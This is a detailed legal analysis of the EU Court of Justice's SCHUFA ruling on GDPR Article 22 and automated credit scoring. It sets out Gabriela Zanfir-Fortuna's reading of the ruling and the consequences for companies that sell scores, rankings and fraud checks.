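# Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna on the SCHUFA Ruling and Automated Credit Scoring

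## The SCHUFA case and what the Court decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018, restricts decisions about people made without human involvement. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, first interpreted the article on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), a dispute over a German consumer's credit score. Such a score estimates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments. Most people call the case SCHUFA, after the company that produced the score. The Court held that producing a score can itself be a decision under Article 22, even though a bank, not SCHUFA, grants or refuses the loan.

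Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, a data protection scholar, read the ruling as confirming a ban by default. She was then vice president for global privacy at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, and is now its vice president for global policy, according to her FPF staff page. Earlier, she worked for the European Data Protection Supervisor, on the team that advised EU lawmakers while they drafted the GDPR, according to her World Bank profile.

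### What Article 22 provides

Paragraph 1 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely on automated processing, including profiling", and that has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Article 4(4) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention.

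Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and a controller (the body that decides why and how personal data are processed). It is also allowed if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The safeguards depend on which exception applies. For contract and consent, paragraph 3 requires the controller to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Under paragraph 4, an automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

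Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also entitles a person who faces an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide this information without being asked. Article 6 applies to every use of personal data, whether or not it involves an automated decision, and requires one of six legal bases, among them consent, contract and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets an organisation process data without consent if the person's interests do not outweigh the organisation's.

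### The refused loan

A lender can judge an applicant on its own data or buy an assessment from a credit agency. Belgium and France have no such agencies, as Nathan Genicot notes in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), but in Germany SCHUFA, a private company, is central to consumer lending. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press report on a later stage of the case, SCHUFA holds 943 million records on 67.9 million people and 6 million businesses and handles about 320,000 inquiries a day. To calculate a score, it places a person in a group of people with similar characteristics whose past behaviour it knows. It then assumes the person will behave as the group did, so a careful payer who shares the characteristics of careless ones will score badly.

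In July 2018, the claimant, whom the Court calls OQ, applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a scorecard made only for that bank. On this scorecard, the score meant a "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank turned her down, although PPC Land reports that SCHUFA's database contained no negative payment entries about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA for access to her data and for the erasure of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it would not say which factors it had used for hers or how it had weighted them, claiming that these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions. Much of the later argument concerns this last claim, because if SCHUFA decides nothing, Article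 15(1)(h) does not oblige it to explain its logic.

On 18 October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse. The commissioner declined to act on 3 June 2020, saying that nobody had shown a breach of section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the German provision on scoring. OQ challenged that decision in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 the court stayed the case and referred two questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The Wiesbaden court first asked whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. If the answer was no, it also asked whether the GDPR leaves room for national rules on scoring like section 31.

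SCHUFA tried to have the reference dismissed. It argued that a court could not review the substance of the commissioner's decision, and that the questions no longer mattered because SCHUFA had given OQ enough information and had erased the score. The Court rejected both objections in paragraphs 35 and 38.

### The Court's reasoning

The Court began with the wording of Article 22(1). In paragraph 43, it drew from that wording three conditions that must all be met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

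The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court gave the word a broad meaning in paragraphs 44 to 46 of its judgment. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person even if they don't change the person's legal position, and recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court therefore concluded that the concept is wide enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability value.

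The Court addresses automation only in paragraph 47. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's activity is profiling, and the Court treated the condition as met for that reason. This works only because the Court had already treated the score itself as the decision. Nobody at SCHUFA assesses the individual applicant, and a bank employee who later looks at the file doesn't change how the score was produced. Human involvement at the lender therefore does not take the score outside Article 22 on this point, but it is relevant to the next condition.

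That condition is the effect on the person. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". It said in paragraphs 48 and 49 that such a score at least affects the person significantly, and concluded in paragraph 50 that where the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is in itself a decision within Article 22(1). Genicot remarks in Verfassungsblog that the Court seems to have swapped two of its conditions. The real dispute was whether SCHUFA decides anything, yet the Court settled it under the heading of effects, by looking at what banks do with the score. The objection is fair as a point of drafting but does not change the outcome. It does show how much the ruling depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding, which it was not the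 Court's role to test.

The Court also argued from the law's purpose. If the score were only a preparatory act and the lender alone took the decision, it reasoned in paragraphs 61 to 63, there would be a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection. The agency would escape the requirements of Article 22 even though its automated calculation had in effect settled the matter. The applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which would have taken no decision, and could not get one from the lender, which generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. OQ had faced the first of these problems herself. This is the more persuasive part of the judgment because it does not depend on stretching the everyday sense of "decision". It rests on the principle that splitting a process between two companies should not leave the person with fewer rights than if one company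 had done everything.

The Court also held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if nobody invokes it (paragraph 52). The "right" in its text therefore differs from the right to object to direct marketing, which a person has to claim. Automated decisions are allowed only under the three exceptions in Article 22(2) (paragraph 53). A score that falls under Article 22(1) is prohibited unless one of those exceptions applies and the requirements of Article 22(3) and (4) are met (paragraph 64). Zanfir-Fortuna's phrase, a ban by default, comes closest to this part of the judgment.

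Since the answer to the first question was yes, the Court left the second unanswered.

### Section 31 and the return to Wiesbaden

It was still undecided whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden court had said that section 31 was the only law that could authorise the scores under Article 22(2)(b), and it doubted that the section did so.

Section 31 permits the "use" of a probability value for deciding on a contract with a person, subject to conditions. The data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and the score may not rest on address data alone. If the agency uses address data, the person must be told beforehand. An agency may count unpaid debts only if they are well established, for instance because a court has confirmed them, the debtor has acknowledged them, or the debtor has let two written reminders pass without contesting the claim. The difficulty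 is that "use" describes what the bank does. If producing the score is itself the decision, the German legislature had regulated a different act from the one that needed authorising.

The Court did not resolve this, and in paragraph 72 it told the Wiesbaden court to determine whether section 31 counts as an authorising law and, if so, whether it meets the GDPR's other requirements. The law must contain safeguards, including human intervention and measures against error and discrimination. The processing must also satisfy Articles 5 and 6, which set out the general principles and the legal bases. Member States may not add their own rules to consent, contract or legitimate interest, and under paragraph 70 they may not fix the outcome of the balancing of interests in advance. According to paragraph 71, if section 31 proved incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis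 and would also automatically be in breach of the prohibition in Article 22(1).

The Wiesbaden court gave judgment almost two years later, on 19 November 2025. The commissioner, who lost, describes the outcome in the annual report of his office, the Hessischer Beauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, titled *54. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz / 8. Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025). The court found that SCHUFA had produced OQ's score purely automatically and had not explained it adequately. SCHUFA need not disclose its algorithm, but it must describe the procedure it actually applied so that OQ can understand which of her data it used and how. The court ordered the commissioner to take action against SCHUFA but let him choose the measure. The judgment was not final at the time of his report, and PPC Land adds that the court allowed an appeal.

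Neither account mentions a ruling on section 31. OQ's claim could succeed without one, because the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) depends on whether there is an automated decision, not on whether that decision is lawful. So the question that the Court of Justice sent back appears to have gone unanswered in the case that raised it.

The German legislature has since addressed the doubts about section 31 for future scores. A first bill for a new section 37a lapsed, as Blasek (2025) noted in lecture slides, but a second passed, and the section took effect on 20 November 2026. Six days later the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, published its reading of the new text, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). On its reading, section 37a turns the old section 31 into an exception under Article 22(2)(b),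 and is clearer on this point than section 31 was. It does not provide a legal basis under Article 6, so controllers still need a separate one. The legislature's explanatory memorandum presents the change as a response to the Court's case law. That suggests the doubts about section 31 were serious enough to act on, but it does not settle whether a valid law authorised scores from before November 2026.

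### Which scores the ruling covers

In the operative part of the judgment, in paragraph 73, the Court held that producing a score is an automated decision "where a third party, to which that probability value is transmitted, draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Summaries often omit this condition. The holding does not cover a score that no one receives or that a lender treats as a minor factor.

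The Munich appeal court (OLG München) applied the condition in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 03.02.2025* (2025), a notice of how it intended to rule in another scoring dispute. According to the headnotes, Article 22(1) does not forbid merely creating scores, which is an internal matter with no effect on the person. Whether a decision depended on the score must be examined case by case, so a claimant cannot use Article 22(1) to obtain a general order against scoring. Pfitzer reports in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that this dependence has become easier to prove since a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

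The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that scores outside Article 22 still need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, like any other processing. A score that falls under Article 22 may still be lawful if the contract, authorising-law or consent exception covers it.

Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog that, under this condition, the same score can be a decision if a bank treats it as the only criterion but not if the bank considers it among other things. This is awkward for the agency, which must inform people under Articles 13 and 14 before it processes their data, when it may not know who will buy the score or how heavily the buyer will rely on it. Landlords, employers and insurers use such scores too. Genicot suggests going further than the Court and treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose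 scores to consumers, along with the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

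## Her reading: a ban by default, without legitimate interest as a basis

Zanfir-Fortuna claims that the GDPR itself prohibits subjecting people to automated decisions that substantially affect their lives, and that the ruling removes legitimate interest as a lawful basis for scoring people with their personal data. Both claims come from *Landmark EU ruling declares automated scoring systems using personal data unlawful*, an article that the law firm Preiskel & Co published on the legal website Mondaq on 20 December 2023.

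The firm paraphrased her rather than quoting her. This matters mostly for the second claim, where a caveat about which scores she meant could easily have been lost. The firm's own summary is too broad. It opens by calling decision-making through scoring systems unlawful, but the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes scoring as "permitted only under certain conditions".

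### The 2022 report

Zanfir-Fortuna held the first view well before the Court ruled. In May 2022 FPF published a report on automated decision-making that she had written with Sebastião Barros Vale, then its EU policy counsel. According to the extract reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*, the report covers material released up to April 2022. Most of it summarizes more than 70 cases, of which 19 are court rulings and the rest are enforcement decisions, opinions and guidance from data protection authorities. The cases come from 18 states of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

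According to FPF's unsigned announcement of the report *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, the authorities had interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition rather than "a prerogative that individuals can exercise". The report's two authors used the same language under their own names that month, when Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) referred to the "ADM prohibition" (ADM is short for automated decision-making) and its exceptions in their slides, *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*. This is good evidence of how regulators leaned, though not of a consensus, because the announcement gives no figure for how many authorities had taken a position. It also covers authorities, not courts. The Court of Justice answered the question 19 months later.

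Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna also found that the rest of the GDPR had protected people in cases decided without applying Article 22. In France and Sweden, schools had used live facial recognition to control entry and record attendance. Courts and authorities found this unlawful without considering whether Article 22 applied, because the schools had no legal basis and the practice was neither necessary nor proportionate. The Dutch authority found that a government system for detecting benefit fraud breached the principle of fairness by considering whether childcare benefit claimants had dual nationality. In nearly all the cases of unlawful automation, the authorities went beyond fines and gave specific orders, such as to stop the practice or delete the data.

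Protection for decisions that didn't meet the conditions of Article 22 was weaker when people wanted an explanation. According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, most courts and authorities held that a company owes "meaningful information" about the logic of a decision only if the decision meets those conditions. They name the Austrian authority as the exception, since it recognised a right to know how a company had calculated a marketing score.

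### A prohibition or a right to invoke

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a survey of the law whose account of credit scoring predates the ruling, notes that many scholars "assume" that the right in Article 22 implies a prohibition. The text does not state one. Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions, and it appears alongside the rights of access, erasure and objection, which people must exercise themselves. Article 9, by contrast, says that processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited", so the legislature knew how to write an explicit ban. On the rival reading, a company may make automated decisions about a person until that person objects, and the exceptions in Article 22(2) are the cases where an objection fails.

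That reading fits the wording but makes the rest of the article odd. An exception for explicit consent would serve little purpose if decisions were allowed until someone objected, since people who have just agreed to a decision are unlikely to object to it. The safeguards would also be misplaced. Someone whose decision was necessary for a contract would have a right to human review from the start, while someone whose decision fell under no exception would have no protection until they objected, which they could do only if they knew about the decision.

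The Court of Justice of the EU settled the dispute in a single sentence of paragraph 52, after citing its Advocate General, the independent adviser who gives an opinion before the judges rule. It did not discuss the contrast with Article 9, but in paragraph 57 it did explain the strict conditions by Article 22's purpose of protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing. The result seems right, but the Court gave surprisingly little reasoning for such an important point.

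If Article 22 is a prohibition, a company must have an exception in place before it makes its first decision, and an authority can act even if nobody has objected. Lawyers at the firm Fieldfisher, in their podcast *Bytesize Legal Updates*, contrast Article 22 with the rights of access and deletion, which depend on the individual exercising them. If Article 22 were only a right to object, an agency could score people on the basis of legitimate interest and stop only for the few who complained. Zanfir-Fortuna's claim that legitimate interest cannot serve as a basis therefore depends on her reading of Article 22 as a ban.

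### The three exceptions, applied to a scoring agency

Legitimate interest has never been among the exceptions in Article 22(2). The ruling didn't change those exceptions, but it changed who has to satisfy one. Until then, an agency could describe its scores as preparation for someone else's decision, as SCHUFA did. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender". On this point Zanfir-Fortuna is plainly right, because the agency now needs an exception and its commercial interests, however reasonable, do not provide one.

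Explicit consent is in principle the simplest exception. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe it as a stricter requirement than ordinary consent, which a company might meet with a signed written statement, and they cite a ruling by Italy's highest civil court that consent is valid only if the person is adequately informed. An agency rarely deals with the people it scores, so in practice the lender would have to collect the consent for it and explain a calculation that the lender generally does not understand. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if applicants who refuse it get no loan.

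An authorising law is more practical for an agency but depends on the country. In Germany the old section 31 was doubtful, and the new section 37a has applied only since November 2026. Section 152 of Austria's trade regulations covers credit agencies, but the Austrian data protection authority held that it did not authorise automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*.

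The contract exception is the hardest to assess because the consumer's contract is with the lender, not the scoring agency. Article 22(2)(a) covers decisions necessary for a contract between the person and "a data controller", and the word "a" leaves some room to argue that a contract with the lender is enough. The Court's own reasoning arguably supports this too. The Court wanted to stop companies from weakening people's rights by dividing a process between them. But if a bank that scores its own applicants can rely on the contract exception, it is odd to forbid an agency from making the same calculation for the same loan.

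The main obstacle to this argument is the necessity requirement. Lenders in Belgium and France manage without such agencies, so it is hard to argue that a loan contract requires an agency's score. Even if the exception applied, the agency would have to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). The Court did not rule on the point.

On 25 September 2025, the Austrian authority ruled on a rejection by the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. An intermediary had applied to the supplier on a consumer's behalf on 17 October 2023. The supplier sent a welcome message at 13:29 and a rejection at 13:30. Between the two, its system retrieved a score from the credit agency KSV1870 that put the risk of default within 12 months at 3.53%. The authority found that no human had taken part in the rejection. It held that KSV1870 had itself made an automated decision and that no exception covered it. There was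 no consent and no authorising law, and, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports, no contract between KSV1870 and the consumer. The authority did not let the agency rely on the supplier's contract.

The authority did let the supplier rely on that contract. Unsere Wasserkraft receives between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month and argued that checking them by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees. PPC Land reports that the authority accepted this, and also accepted that demanding payment in advance would make the supplier less competitive. This is a generous view of what is "necessary", since it comes close to including whatever is cheaper, and a court may well take a stricter one. Strangely, it also means the supplier may automatically reject people using a score that the agency may not lawfully produce. The decision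 was not final when noyb, the privacy group that brought the complaint, announced it in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025), and noyb expected both companies to appeal.

### What remains of legitimate interest

Even when an exception under Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition, the agency still needs a legal basis under Article 6. On this point, the judgment does not support the second claim as Preiskel & Co reported it. In paragraph 69, the Court of Justice of the EU listed legitimate interest, alongside consent and contract, among the legal bases "likely to apply" in a case like OQ's. The rule in paragraph 70 that member states may not fix the balancing of interests in advance would also be pointless if legitimate interest no longer had any role in scoring.

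These paragraphs call for caution. NYU's *The European Court of Justice Tightens the Requirements for Credit Scoring* separates the Court's answer to the question referred from its more general hints about what the Wiesbaden court should do next, and the passage on Article 6 belongs with the hints. The phrase "likely to apply" is also not a finding that SCHUFA's interests outweigh OQ's. Still, the passage shows that legitimate interest cannot lift the prohibition but may supply the legal basis once something else has lifted it.

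This distinction now has practical consequences in Germany. On the German authorities' reading, an agency that relies on section 37a for the exception must still find a legal basis elsewhere. Legitimate interest is the obvious candidate, because relying on consent would defeat the purpose of an authorising law and the contract is with the lender, not the agency. A German agency may therefore end up relying on legitimate interest for the scores that the ruling brought under Article 22.

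The Court examined legitimate interest at length on the same day, in a second judgment about SCHUFA, *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22* (2023). The claimants, UF and AB, had been discharged from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany's public insolvency register shows such a discharge for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries into its own database and kept them for three years, under a code of conduct for credit agencies. When the commissioner in Hesse refused to order the entries deleted, UF and AB went to the Wiesbaden court.

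Everyone involved agreed that only legitimate interest could justify the storage. The Court set out three conditions in paragraph 75: the controller or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not take precedence. It accepted in paragraph 83 that lenders have a legitimate interest in assessing the people they lend to, and noted in the next three paragraphs that EU consumer credit law obliges them to do so, partly to protect the borrower.

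SCHUFA lost on the balancing of interests. A discharge is meant to let a person re-enter economic life, and an agency that keeps counting it as a negative factor undermines that aim. The German legislature limited the public entry to six months, and so had already decided that the person's interests prevail after that. The Court concluded in paragraph 99 that legitimate interest cannot justify keeping the data any longer. It left the Wiesbaden court to weigh whether SCHUFA may hold a parallel copy during the first six months. SCHUFA now keeps insolvency data for only six months, according to PwC Legal.

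The law firm Ashurst concluded from this judgment that legitimate interest is the only valid legal basis for data processing by credit agencies. Preiskel & Co drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same day's rulings, reporting that legitimate interest was no longer available. Both readings go too far. The Court recorded in paragraph 74 that the parties agreed on the legal basis for this particular storage, and in the scoring judgment it named consent and contract as possible bases too. The judgments deal with different steps in an agency's work. Collecting and storing data can rest on legitimate interest if the balancing of interests favours the agency, while producing a score on which a lender draws strongly first needs an exception to the ban.

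If nobody draws strongly on a score, it stays outside Article 22, and legitimate interest remains available for it as it was before the ruling. This is consistent with Zanfir-Fortuna's earlier slides with Barros Vale, which state that automated processing outside Article 22 needs a lawful ground but don't exclude any. The Austrian order against KSV1870 is also limited, covering only scores used for automated decisions about the complainant. The trade association DigitalEurope, in *Legitimate interest* (2024), calls this legal basis particularly relevant to "automated decision-making". That is true of automated processing outside Article 22 but not of the decisions the article prohibits.

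Below the threshold, people do have to invoke their rights. Article 21 lets a person object to profiling based on legitimate interest, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The agency must then stop unless it needs the data for legal claims or can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

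## What the ruling means for AI-driven decisions

Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data, so the same rules apply to a simple scorecard and a large machine-learning model. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company that sells scores, rankings of job applicants or fraud warnings may now be making an automated decision itself, even if it never deals with the person being assessed and has no say in what the buyer does.

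### Duties move up the supply chain

Suppose a company ranks job applicants for employers, and an employer interviews only the top ten. If the Court's reasoning carries over, the ranking company needs explicit consent, an authorising law or a contract that covers its ranking. It must tell applicants about the ranking without being asked, and explain the logic to anyone who requests it. If it relies on consent or contract, it also needs someone who can review contested rankings, which is difficult if the product was designed to run without staff.

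Applying the ruling to other AI-driven decisions is an inference, because the Court ruled only on a probability value about someone's ability to pay. *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), argues that courts should confine the ruling to credit cases with similar facts. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies. It warns that a broad reading would also cover companies that sell identity checks, fraud detection and money-laundering controls. That is probably right, but the Court's reasoning doesn't seem limited to loans. The Court relied on a broad meaning of "decision" and on the danger of splitting a process between two companies, and neither depends on the product. Recital 71 also mentions online recruiting alongside online credit.

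Some AI suppliers will escape these duties because they are not controllers. SCHUFA keeps its own database and decides how to calculate its scores. A software company that licenses a model to a bank, which runs it on its own applicants, normally does neither. If the company runs the model for the bank and only on the bank's instructions, it is a processor, the GDPR's term for one that handles data on a controller's behalf. In both cases the Article 22 duties stay with the bank, whereas a supplier that used the same model to produce and sell its own scores could have those duties itself.

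### When a buyer "draws strongly" on a score

The Court set no percentage for this test. The nearest thing to a benchmark is the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

In an invented example, two lenders buy the same score from the same agency and use the same cutoff. Of every 100 applicants below it, Lender A refuses 97. Lender B's system marks all 100 for refusal, but its staff read each file and overturn 40 of the refusals, perhaps because an applicant has a new job or has paid off an old debt.

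Lender A's practice matches the Wiesbaden finding, so the agency is very likely making automated decisions about Lender A's applicants. Having an employee sign each refusal would not help the agency. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that even when a bank employee reviews a SCHUFA score by hand, the score nearly always determines the outcome.

Lender B is harder to classify. It still refuses 60 of the 100, so the score clearly matters, but its staff change the outcome so often that it is hard to say the score determines it. A court would probably find that Lender B does not draw strongly on the score, though the judgment does not rule out the opposite finding.

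The percentages can also mislead. If Lender A also refused 90 of every 100 applicants above the cutoff, because it lends only to people with large deposits, falling below the cutoff would add just seven refusals per hundred. Most of the refusals would then be due to the deposit requirement, not the score. And if Lender B's staff reviewed only the refusals that applicants had complained about, we could learn nothing from the 40 reversals about everyone else, whose applications the score alone would have settled. To judge the score's influence, we need to know how often a different score would have led to a different outcome, which we can learn from the lender's records but usually not from the agency's.

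### What counts as human involvement

Lender B's position depends on its staff really making the decisions. In their 2022 report, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that courts and authorities judge this by looking at the whole organisation around a decision, including how it is structured, who reports to whom and whether staff have been trained effectively.

For Lender B, that means asking whether a loan officer can depart from the score without a manager's approval, has information beyond the score, and knows how the score can go wrong. Officers will also reverse very few decisions if they have to justify every reversal but no refusal. But a low reversal rate doesn't prove that staff are rubber-stamping, since they would also have little to correct if the score were accurate.

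In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had done little more than a symbolic review of the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud.

If a lender's human review is more than a formality, the lender's refusal is not based solely on automated processing, and the agency's score is less likely to count as a decision. If the review is only a formality, both companies may be making automated decisions about the same person, as the Austrian authority found with KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft.

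### Can a seller answer for its buyers?

The main objection to the ruling is that it makes a seller responsible for conduct it cannot see. CIPL says that service providers "may not be party" to the automated process that uses their output, which can combine inputs from several companies. It adds that agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to decide on the score alone, and that financial regulators hold the lender responsible and do not let it outsource its obligations. A stronger version of the argument is that a seller cannot know or control how buyers use a score, so its compliance with Article 22 depends on what they do.

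The Court answered that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making the decision, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender could not. This is a good reason to make the agency explain, and CIPL itself lists among the judgment's key points that SCHUFA was better placed than the lender to do so. But this reasoning doesn't show how an agency can find out what its buyers do with the scores.

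This objection is weaker for credit scoring, though. SCHUFA calculated OQ's score on a scorecard made only for TeamBank, so it knew who would use the score and for what. An agency can also require its buyers to report how often they refuse people below a cutoff. A contract clause against sole reliance is a weaker protection, because the test depends on what the lender actually does. CIPL concedes that it is "not uncommon" for financial institutions to refuse a loan initially because of a low score alone.

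The objection is stronger for fraud detection. Within moments, a bank may combine a purchased risk score with data about the customer's device, email address, phone number and location. If no single input settles the outcome, no seller is making the decision, and the bank is responsible for the result. That seems right, and the "draws strongly" test already allows it. CIPL also argues that a buyer who sets the risk parameters should bear responsibility, which is reasonable where the buyer really controls the calculation. CIPL says fraud checks protect customers, which is true for victims of identity theft but not for customers the system wrongly flags, who are the ones who need an explanation.

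CIPL also predicts that if the ruling discourages scoring, lenders will rely on their own checks, become more cautious and lend less to those who most need credit. It gives no figures, and lenders in Belgium and France offer consumer credit without agencies like SCHUFA, which suggests that the effect is at least manageable.

### The French benefits fund

The Mondaq article that reported Zanfir-Fortuna's comments also discussed France's family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), which has used a risk-scoring algorithm since 2010. According to the article, the algorithm scores 13.8 million households every month, and a score that indicates possible fraud can trigger a home inspection. Bastien Le Querrec of La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, argued that such systems should fall under the ruling unless French law specifically authorises them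 and they comply strictly with EU data protection rules.

The CNAF's case differs from SCHUFA because the fund both calculates the score and acts on it, so no third party buys it, and its relationship with the household is not contractual. The fund could also argue that an inspector, not the algorithm, establishes whether anything is wrong. But the Court accepted that a decision can be a "measure" and that an earlier step can count as a decision. If the score almost entirely determines who gets an inspection, the choice of household is automated, whatever the inspector does afterwards.

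The remaining question is the effect on the person. Most of the 13.8 million households never notice their score, and by the Munich court's reasoning, calculating it alone would not be a decision. But a home inspection with part of the family's income at stake plausibly affects the household as much as being refused a loan of 5,000 euros, although the Court has not ruled on such a case.

Zanfir-Fortuna's claim about legitimate interest does not affect the CNAF, because Article 6 of the GDPR already bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interest when performing their tasks. Her other claim, the ban by default, would affect it a great deal. Asking benefit claimants to consent to fraud checks is hardly realistic, so the CNAF would need an authorising law with proper safeguards, as Le Querrec argued.

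In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that it breaches data protection law and discriminates against the people it scores. According to the Mondaq article, France's health insurance, old-age insurance and employment agencies use similar algorithms, so the case could have consequences well beyond one fund.

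### Explaining a score

The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) recount in *Explaining credit scores* that a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer's request to extend her contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She sought an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet.

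The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula or an algorithm would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court's Advocate General had proposed much the same in September 2024.

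A company can therefore no longer simply cite trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with OQ, and the Wiesbaden court's judgment of November 2025 is consistent with this. The right still has limits, because an applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with one fewer credit card knows what to change, but not whether the model treats people like her fairly. Langenbucher and Bauer question whether the ruling makes scoring more transparent.

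### Enforcement and SCHUFA's new score

The Austrian decision against KSV1870 in September 2025 applied the SCHUFA ruling directly to a seller of scores. To do so, the authority had to reconstruct what happened inside the energy supplier that bought the score. datenschutz notizen reports that the authority also found that both companies had breached their transparency duties, and reprimanded the energy supplier. KSV1870 may still produce such scores about the complainant with their consent.

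Five days after the Austrian decision, on 30 September 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company had rejected credit card applications without human intervention and had replied with boilerplate when customers asked why. The fine was for the poor explanations, not for automating the rejections. A lender with a valid exception can therefore still face a large fine if it doesn't explain its decisions properly.

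More cases may follow. According to datenschutz notizen, the privacy group noyb has coordinated access requests to the credit agency CRIF by 2,440 people. Their records show more than 28,000 transmitted scores, an average of over eleven per person. noyb alleges that people often cannot trace where CRIF got their data and that CRIF's explanations are inadequate. Outside credit, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an 825 million euro fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

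German courts have been less uniform. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bamberg found an earlier SCHUFA scoring system unlawful in March 2025, and that a court in Bremen has ruled against automated SCHUFA scores with negative legal effects. Christian Solmecke, a consumer lawyer quoted there, sees "a clear direction" in the case law. That is too optimistic, because the Munich appeal court rejected a general ban on creating scores in its notice of February 2025.

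SCHUFA introduced a new score in 2026. It uses twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999 points, and consumers can see how each criterion contributes to their result. This addresses OQ's original complaint, but whether Article 22 covers the score still depends on how heavily lenders rely on it. A clearer score might encourage them to rely on it more.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and privacy law. It would replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a rule that such decisions are allowed only in the three existing cases of contract, authorising law and explicit consent. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

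AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticises the shift away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The objection to the first change seems overstated. A rule that allows something "only where" one of three conditions is met still forbids it in all other cases, arguably more plainly than the present text does. However, courts may read the exceptions more generously if the provision is worded as a permission.

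The change to the contract exception would weaken protection more directly. Unsere Wasserkraft had to argue that checking applications by hand was impractical. Under the Commission's wording, the possibility of a manual check would no longer count against a company. A scoring agency would gain less, because it would still have to show that the loan contract requires an outside score.

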